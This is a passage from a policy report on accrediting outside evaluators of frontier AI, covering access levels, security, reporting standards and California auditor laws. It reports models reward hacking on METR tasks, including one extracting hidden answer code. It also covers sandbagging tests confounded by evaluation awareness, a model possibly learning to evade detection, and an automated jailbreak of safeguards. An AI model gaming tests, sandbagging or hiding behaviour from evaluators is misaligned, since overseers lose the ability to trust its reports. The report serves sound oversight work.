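| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, assurances about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
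| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus methods of internal tests and settings of the released system | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

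They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for big jumps in ability, and AL3 when, for example, a release decision depends on the result. The evaluators of the two Claude models had about a quarter of the time that even AL1 requires.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model or had received more than 20 business days for an evaluation. The embedded teams that arrived in the autumn have much longer. But an employee who can read internal reports may be unable to inspect activations, so an embedded team could have AL3 time and information but only AL1 access to the model.

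Published definitions of the access levels already differ. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, uses the same three levels but places the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A developer that had agreed to provide "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the chain of thought without breaching the contract. Until one body maintains the definitions, contracts should list the specific items evaluators can access.

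### What "appropriate" access means in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories promise outside evaluators "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can use "as appropriate" to argue that a particular test doesn't need a particular item, although the list looks compulsory because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum.

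The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Under this definition, an evaluator and a developer could still disagree about whether a biology test needs gradients. The Code is much clearer about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code because developers already commonly give black-box access before release. They call AL2 the state of the art because companies had offered its main elements, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities, in some form. This is their own reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that meeting either standard may not be enough to comply with it.

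AL1 is probably too low a minimum for a new frontier model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, states in its opening principles that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under Charnock and colleagues' mapping, AL2 is therefore the usual starting point, and they think developers could provide it today. "Best practice" is also a weak benchmark because the Code defines it by what developers accept, so the standard could fall if they all became more restrictive.

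EU officials have drafted more precise access terms for the Commission's own evaluations. The draft rule, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed in April, lists model weights (the trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that a developer gives its employees. A similar list for private evaluators would settle many arguments about what "appropriate" access means.

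### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot give serious help to a novice seeking a biological weapon, and a team of biologists has to check this.

With access to only the public version, the team could report that the model refuses direct requests and that the few workarounds they tried also failed. The team would learn almost nothing about what the model could do without its safeguards.

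At AL1, the team could put the same questions to the helpful-only version and read its chain of thought. The team might also test whether the model can diagnose mistakes in harmless laboratory procedures that need similar skills. A more direct test would compare novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet, but the team could rarely recruit volunteers and run laboratory work within 20 business days. If the model did badly, the team could report that it had used prompts and ordinary tools and found no serious help from the model, though a model that hid its ability during tests could produce the same result.

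Fine-tuning at AL2 would let the team check whether a little training brings out an ability that prompts missed. Training on biology papers may also teach the model something new, so the team could give an older, weaker model the same training for comparison. If both improved equally, the training probably supplied the knowledge. If only the new model improved sharply, it probably had more ability to begin with. If the new model still gave no serious help after this training, the team could report a stronger finding than prompts alone would support.

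At AL3, the team could also search the training data for dangerous material that the developer's filters had missed, look inside the model for signs of hidden knowledge, and read the developer's test transcripts. This would support the most confident conclusion, but evaluators still could not say that the model "cannot" do something, because they can misjudge a model even after training it, and the tools for reading its internal activity are unreliable.

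Proving the claim false requires much less access. If the helpful-only version guides a volunteer through the hardest steps at AL1, the team can report that result without access to gradients. A developer that wants an evaluator to endorse a reassuring claim should therefore expect to give more access than one that admits the danger.

A developer that admits its model is dangerous will usually rely on safeguards to make it safe, so evaluators need access to those safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safeguards and details of how the safeguards are designed and where they are known to be weak. Charnock and colleagues report that this helped the institutes find flaws more accurately.

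### Why developers limit access

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers decide the timing and depth of outside tests based on the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. The Forum warns that repeating a developer's tests may be infeasible if doing so would reveal sensitive information or require "company-sensitive IP" or infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely. It adds that thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work.

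Fear of leaks has some basis. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe did not involve evaluators, so they illustrate how access can go wrong but don't establish how often evaluators cause such problems. Their risk ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and Google supported the project.

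Evaluators can answer that Meta handed out copies of its model, whereas most evaluations can run on the developer's servers. Running them there reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a commercial model's architecture from the log-probabilities it returned, but they think AL2 access is unlikely to pose significant security risks, given controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements.

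Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators remember what they learn. Someone who sees how one developer filters its training data may unintentionally use the idea when advising another. Separate teams for each developer would help, but the field is so small that it can barely staff them. Rotating evaluators among developers protects their independence but also spreads this knowledge further.

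Testing also conflicts with release schedules. Four weeks of testing may delay a launch, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the evaluator reports on a version nobody will use. An evaluator could start on an earlier version and repeat a small set of tests on the final one. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release. Its practices build on AEF-1, a standard it helped the AI Evaluator Forum write. If SecureBio considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report, which gives the developer more reason to grant access.

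### What evaluators owe in return

The Code requires outside evaluators to have suitable security procedures and to protect confidential business information. Signatories must also run background checks on contractors who could reach unreleased model weights. The duty to give evaluators access does not override that requirement.

Hurel and colleagues propose that developers issue logins that expire automatically and require a physical security key. For the deepest access, evaluators could work in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that isolates the model and the tests from the rest of the machine. Evaluators would train their staff in security, store transcripts safely, destroy data when the contract requires it, and report any breach. Charnock and colleagues add supervised reading rooms for documents that should not leave the building. They caution that enclaves remain inconvenient,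 partly because everyone involved has to be online at once.

One of these controls conflicts with the Code. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries to catch theft, but the Code forbids signatories to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. This rule protects the test, since a developer that saw the questions could train the model on them or patch only the weaknesses they exposed. The developer could instead log who connected, when, and how much data they received. An independent custodian could keep the full record and open it only after a suspected breach.

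If the biologists find a prompt that gets past every safeguard, publishing it immediately would help attackers before the developer could respond. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. The contract should also set a date after which the evaluator may publish the finding without the dangerous details, so that the developer can't delay publication indefinitely.

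SecureBio lets developers read its reports in advance and mark confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous biological details. Neither the evaluator nor the developer is well placed to decide whether an unfavourable result is also a trade secret. A neutral reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could settle such disputes quickly.

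### Earning access through accreditation

Developers and evaluators now negotiate access case by case. Hurel and colleagues found that access decisions were ad hoc and security expectations inconsistent. An evaluator that works with six developers may have to pass six security reviews, and a small evaluator may run out of time or money before it tests anything.

An accreditation body could check the evaluator's security once, and each developer could accept the result. Hurel and colleagues organise their controls by type of risk, but the body could rearrange them by access level, roughly like this:

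| Access | Security the evaluator would have to show | Where the work would happen |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Named and trained staff, hardware login keys, safe storage of transcripts, a plan for reporting breaches | The evaluator's offices |
| AL2 | The same, plus background checks and isolated computers for hazardous results | The evaluator's offices, with fine-tuning on the developer's servers |
| AL3 | The same, plus a separate team for each developer | The developer's premises or a secure enclave |

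The requirements should also depend on how dangerous the model is. A stolen login to a helpful-only model provides only AL1 access, but it could give an attacker direct help with a weapon, while stolen log-probabilities would mostly interest a competitor. An accreditation body might therefore require background checks at AL1 for a highly capable model.

Accreditation of evaluators' information security could start before the rest. Certifiers already assess companies against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, while testing an evaluator's skill at elicitation requires new reference models and proficiency tests. An accreditation body could build on the existing assessments and add rules for hazardous model outputs. A university group that did its AL3 work on the developer's premises would avoid the cost of building its own secure facility.

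Accreditation would make an evaluator eligible for access but would not oblige developers to grant it. Developers would have to commit to giving each accredited evaluator they hire the level of access that matches its security and the claim being tested. A developer that refuses should have to give a specific written reason, such as a security flaw discovered since the last assessment, and a neutral body should hear appeals. Otherwise developers could keep negotiating access as before, and accreditation would be one more hurdle for evaluators.

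### Legal protection

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. An outside researcher who tests a public model without a contract may lose their account or face a lawsuit for such an attempt, even if the purpose is to report a flaw. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, experts called for "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. These would complement the one that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors who miss a flaw despite sound work.

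A developer could provide part of this protection today by promising not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. It would have to define good faith narrowly enough to exclude attackers, for example by requiring researchers to report flaws promptly, leave other users' data alone and keep dangerous details private. Full protection needs legislation because such a promise cannot bind a prosecutor, though the developer's permission would weaken a charge of unauthorised access.

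Evaluators under contract need protection mainly when they publish unfavourable conclusions. A developer could claim that the report breaches a confidentiality agreement, and defending against even a weak claim could cost a small non-profit more than it can afford. Contracts should therefore state that unfavourable conclusions are not confidential. They should also let the evaluator warn the authorities about a serious danger without the developer's consent.

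A safe harbour that covers only lawsuits and account bans would still let a developer refuse to work with the evaluator again. Multi-year contracts would help only if they guaranteed access for the whole term.

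## What standards for methods and reports must require

An evaluator with the right access can still publish a number that nobody can interpret. If the hacking team reports that a new model completed 40% of its exercises, an insurer needs to know which harness the model used, what budget it had, and whether the team checked for cheating. Evaluators usually measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. ISO/IEC 17025 requires an accredited laboratory to validate its methods and report clearly, but it has no rules specific to AI models.

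Three voluntary documents go further. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a developer's view of what outside evaluators should do and report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU.

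### Three claims and their set-ups

The hacking team might want to claim that the model can break into web servers when a skilled user sets it up well. OpenAI recommends testing such a claim with the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's practice networks when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant parts of a long session, so a team whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model.

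To show that one model is better at hacking than another, evaluators must test both with the same exercises, scoring and budget. They must also use the same harness for both, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance, though this may understate what both models can do. AISI accepts that risk when it measures time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. AISI gives every model a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

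To support a claim that safeguards stop attackers, evaluators have to act as an attacker with a stated level of skill and resources. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout long tasks. Testing with simple prompts alone would have supported only a narrower claim about careless attackers. OpenAI adds that testing with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

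A result that supports one claim may be useless for another. AISI's capped scores can rank models, but they cannot show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The playbook leaves out claims about misalignment, such as whether a model tends to deceive its users, because OpenAI thinks the harness's effect on tests for them needs more research. An accreditation standard would need separate rules for these claims.

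### How much the method can change a result

#### Budget

In an AISI test on a practice network, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI quotes this gain without the starting score, so readers cannot tell whether a relative gain of 59% means, for example, a rise from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 80%. A good reporting standard would require the starting score.

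AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. If a doubling adds 4 points, a tenfold increase (about 3.3 doublings) adds 13, and gaining another 13 requires another tenfold increase. On a suite of short cyber tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator with a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as failures.

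More tokens do not improve scores on every benchmark. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, levelled off within the standard budget. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. AISI estimated that an AI agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A team that stops at 100 million tokens therefore cannot conclude that a model is incapable of a week-long attack.

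A standard should require scores at several budgets and a statement of whether the score was still rising at the largest, because a single budget fixed for every test would soon be wrong. If the score was still rising, the evaluator should call the result a lower bound, as OpenAI recommends.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to report the expected cost of each success. For example, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the document published with the model, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of AISI's ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. One success therefore took up to a billion tokens, which a well-funded attacker might be happy to pay for. This estimate is very rough, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

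#### Scoring and chance

The same attempts can yield very different success rates, depending on how a report counts them. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, the security firm Irregular gave the model 11 long hacking challenges. The model solved seven (64%), but its average success rate was only 26%. In OpenAI's practice networks, a model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 5% chance per attempt would pass 56% of the time. Reports should give both the share of tasks solved and the average success rate, because an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success, while a company deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how often it fails.

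Small differences between models may also be due to chance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. A more sensitive check counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Even if there were only four such questions and the rival got all of them right, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

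#### Cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut, such as finding the answer file instead of solving the problem. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it makes such estimates. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. For the others, it relies on experts' estimates or on completion times from its quality checks. It then runs the model six times on every task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

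probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The estimate of h depends heavily on the longest tasks, because the model's failures there show where the curve falls. If cheating turns those failures into successes, the data do little to limit how high the estimate can go.

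This is what happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
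| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

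Few readers could have guessed from the 11.3-hour figure alone how much the result depended on one scoring decision. When cheating could change the conclusion, a standard should therefore require evaluators to report results under each reasonable way of scoring it. The team testing hacking ability should also describe the cheating itself, because a model that breaks into the scoring software has shown some of that ability.

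#### Refusals

Refusals can hide a model's abilities. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests, so it also calculates scores that leave out refused questions. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if they are left out. If it refused mostly the hard questions, 75% is too high. Its true score could be anywhere from 30%, if it knew none of the refused answers, to 90%, if it knew them all. Reports should give the number of refusals so that readers can work out this range. Testing the helpful-only version of the model, which is not trained to refuse, would narrow the range.

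#### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. In one of Apollo Research's tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%. But in 52% of the samples with that incentive, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in an alignment test, and in some it named the type of test. No samples without the incentive showed such signs. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test, so the result supports only the claim that it did not sandbag in this test.

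The system card gives both the score and the awareness figures. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its evaluations, summarizes the whole GPT-5.5 assessment in one sentence, reporting no evidence of substantially elevated risk. That sentence omits evaluation awareness, the main reason for caution, so a standard should require any summary of a sandbagging result to mention it.

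Counting written signs that a model is aware of being tested can also mislead. Mentions of being tested appeared less often in GPT-5.6 Sol's output, but Apollo warned, as quoted by Forkast, that the model's awareness might have become harder to see. The government network likewise tells evaluators that the absence of such signs does not rule out awareness.

Evaluators sometimes cannot reach a conclusion, and an accreditation body should accept that as a finding. Otherwise, evaluators will feel pressure to offer reassurance they cannot support. In early 2026, for example, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card as saying that Apollo first received a version of the model on 24 January, 12 days before the card's publication, and points to evaluation awareness as one of Apollo's reasons.

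### What the three documents require

A report scores 0, half a point or a full point on each of STREAM's 28 criteria. For elicitation, a report must list the prompting methods and tools to earn half a point. A full point also requires details such as the resource limits and how the evaluator designed the prompts. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

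The most useful requirement is that evaluators state which scores would change their conclusions, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one hypothetical example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the test is much easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores lower probably lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, so the model needs further testing. Setting the threshold in advance stops an evaluator or developer from moving it after an unwelcome result.

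STREAM grades only the report, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if the evaluator described all its flaws. Accreditation would therefore also need rules about method, and the network's document supplies some of them. It describes adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid this, it recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test.

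That remedy would make the hacking team's results less precise. Its 50 exercises might split into 3, 35 and 12. At a success rate of 40%, the standard error on 12 exercises is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 12), or 14 percentage points, twice as large as for all 50. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and METR does the reverse, tuning on a small set and testing on a larger one. A standard should require that the sets never overlap and let the evaluator choose the proportions.

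The table compares what the documents ask evaluators to do or disclose.

| Subject | OpenAI playbook | STREAM | Government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Capability, comparison and safeguard tests, especially of agents | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Automated tests using existing benchmarks |
| Purpose | Which of the three claims the test supports | The threat, and the scores that would rule an ability in or out | The objective and exact ability, defined in advance |
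| System tested | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards | Exact version, active safeguards, differences from the released model | Version, provider, settings, safeguards |
| Elicitation and budget | Harness choices, tokens, attempts, time, cost | Prompts, tools, harness, resource limits | Every change and its effect; separate tuning data |
| Uncertainty | No specific measure | Confidence interval or equivalent, number of runs | Standard error or interval |
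| Cheating | How evaluators checked, and the effect on scores | No separate criterion | Secure test environments, transcript checks |
| Evaluation awareness | How evaluators checked | No separate criterion | Report it when the model expresses it |
| Human comparison | Not required | Required, or an explanation and an alternative | Recommended where relevant |
| Risk conclusion | Not required | Required, with disagreements and the time allowed for review | Outside its scope |
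| Conflicts of interest | Not required | Affiliations of those who wrote or graded the test | Not required |

No single document in the table would be enough for accreditation. OpenAI's playbook is strongest on agents and cheating, but an evaluator could follow it without publishing a confidence interval. STREAM does the most to connect a score to a decision, but it predates much of the evidence about cheating and evaluation awareness. The network's document excludes agentic tests, safeguard tests and studies of how much a model helps people, which together make up most of the hacking team's work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will look at agents next.

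ISED fills one gap by including potential conflicts of interest in its minimum disclosures. An accreditation body could combine the four documents into one core list for every test and add requirements for each domain. It should then check what the evaluator reports for each item against the evaluator's logs, since a report can describe transcript reviews that never took place.

### What should stay confidential

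OpenAI's reporting list is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", a phrase that a developer could stretch to cover almost anything. ISED is more specific and names three kinds of material to withhold: dangerous test content, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could leak into training data. It suggests that evaluators may have to keep a large share of their questions private, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material.

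ISED also varies what is disclosed by audience. The hacking team could publish its harness type, budget, scores, refusals and number of cheating attempts. The developer would also receive the jailbreak prompts and exploit code so it could fix the weaknesses. A government institute could see everything, including the private exercises.

STREAM lets evaluators leave out a hazardous detail without losing marks if they show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement about it. This makes the omission easier to trust. The independent party should say exactly what it checked. An insurer can use a statement that "AISI reviewed the elicitation methods and considered them strong", but not one that only confirms "AISI received the report".

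Commercial secrets deserve less protection than weapons instructions. A developer may reasonably hide how its safety filter works, but hiding how often the filter failed would defeat the purpose of the evaluation. If the exact failure rate would help attackers, the report could give a range.

### Assurance levels

A complete report can still rest on weak evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers should place in an audit's conclusions. AALs cover the whole audit, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe only what the evaluator could see and for how long.

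| Level | Main evidence | Length and rough cost | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests of several model versions, a few internal documents, the company's own statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
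| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, logs, incident records, interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Months; $1 million or more | The company's test results are reproducible and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion |
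| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them | Entirely new ways of cheating |

A higher level means the conclusion is more likely to be right, whether or not it is reassuring. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

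Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 with enough investment. But they expect accredited organisations to carry out audits at AAL-2 and above, so nobody can fully meet their description of AAL-2 until a scheme accredits frontier evaluators.

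METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report fits AAL-1. METR tested the model through OpenAI's servers, read its raw reasoning and relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR found the model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. But it warned that a later model might behave better only because it had learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not show whether this had happened. To find out, an auditor would need the deeper access to internal systems that higher levels provide.

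Each level combines access, time and independence, which don't always go together. An embedded team may have plenty of time but little access to the model's internals. Its report should list these elements separately instead of claiming the level that sounds best. Nobody has measured the error rates at each level either, so we don't know how much more reliable an AAL-2 audit is than an AAL-1 audit. Accreditation bodies could begin to find out by asking teams with different amounts of access and time to find the same planted flaws.

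A report at any level also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions their findings depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrade the findings automatically when these change materially. The hacking team should retest if the model gains a tool for browsing internal networks, but not if the chat window gets a new colour scheme.

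### When a developer writes the rules

OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but most of its advice does not look self-serving. Stronger elicitation tends to produce more alarming capability scores, so a company that wanted only reassuring results would encourage weak tests. The playbook also includes examples of results moving in both directions, since larger budgets raised AISI's scores and removing cheating lowered METR's estimate.

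Some of the advice still needs an independent check. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models. Using Codex is sensible for OpenAI's own models, but it could disadvantage a competitor's model that works better with other tools. METR instead tries several harnesses, including Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and its own, on a small set of tasks before choosing among them. A standard for comparing models should require at least one harness that none of the models' developers built.

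Budgets for safeguard tests raise a similar problem. OpenAI is right that a test can assume an unrealistically rich attacker, but a developer could use this argument to dismiss any successful attack as too expensive. AISI's research suggests that tests need much larger budgets than evaluators commonly use. A government institute could resolve this by publishing the attackers' assumed skills and budgets before testing begins. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to include safety margins for the limits of their evaluations, so a safeguard that barely withstands the attacks should not pass.

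Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, not merely confirm a company's chosen methods. When a developer corrects factual errors in a draft, the evaluator should record which corrections it accepted.

Outside bodies have interests too. Several of STREAM's authors work for METR or SecureBio, which would have to follow it, and AI company staff were among the 23 experts who commented. STREAM deliberately avoids requirements that would add much work for company safety teams. This makes adoption more likely, but it also means accreditation bodies should not treat STREAM as the upper limit of what they demand.

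The playbook's most serious omission is control over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in the playbook without disclosing such a right. Accreditation standards should require every report to name anyone who could block or edit it and to describe the changes they requested. Assessors should compare the evaluator's drafts with the published version.

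## Laws that decide who may evaluate AI

Four US states passed laws on outside AI evaluators in 2026. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year but has no system for approving auditors. California will register auditors and designate some as experts, but neither of its two auditor laws requires a developer to hire an auditor. Connecticut has created a small pilot, and Virginia has ordered a study. The EU has loose rules for outside evaluators of general-purpose models and much stricter ones for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

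### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, one of two companion bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a public register of AI auditors. The enacted text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

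A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor for cyber misuse, a team that checks the monitoring is probably conducting a covered audit. The same team could probably sell hacking exercises alone without registering, because these measure only what the model can do. For the same reason, the law may not cover much of the work of METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research.

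#### Does registration test competence?

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and files:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in up to 500 words;
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and its basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

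Nobody has to check whether any of this is good enough. An auditor with no accreditation can leave the accreditation entry blank and still receive a registration number. The agency must also state prominently on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

AB 1405 requires the people assigned to an audit to have, between them, the knowledge and skills it needs, including specialist expertise. Registration records an auditor's claims to competence, but the agency examines those claims only after someone reports a violation. A developer that bought a lenient audit has no reason to report it. The auditor's own employees might, and the law protects them from retaliation.

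The record still lets buyers compare the standards that auditors claim to follow, and an auditor that exaggerates its methods has done so in an official filing. The agency may also adopt further professional standards for competence that registered auditors would have to meet, which could include proficiency tests.

#### Independence, reports and penalties

An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It may not audit a system or control that it helped to design or run. It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the developer in the previous 12 months. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as a conflict, so developers can still choose and pay their auditors.

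The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier versions barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so a lead auditor could start negotiating the day after it ends.

The rules on reports are stronger. The auditor must describe anything in scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. For example, if the developer withheld its monitoring records, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it.

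Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Accountants' standards require professional competence, but the board's experience is with accountants, and it would need outside help to judge whether a firm had tested an AI safeguard properly.

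An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fine and names no penalty for auditors who never register, so any punishment for them would have to come from other California law.

Fees could discourage small evaluators. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. The enacted scheme may cost less, and the agency may charge less than the full cost, but a flat fee near $50,000 would shut out most university groups.

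### California's designated verification organisations

The companion law, SB 813, comes closer to accreditation by letting the same agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). Several US laws and bills use this term for an outside body that government approves to assess AI systems. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the designation means an auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 but has no deadline for designating anyone.

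Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check their answers. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay may not depend on its findings. It could lose its designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses, among other reasons.

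SB 813 does not specify how the agency should judge applicants' competence. The agency could watch them test a model and give them a proficiency test, or it could only read their CVs. The criteria also refer to AI systems "in operation", so it is unclear whether the agency must consider an applicant's skill at testing models before release.

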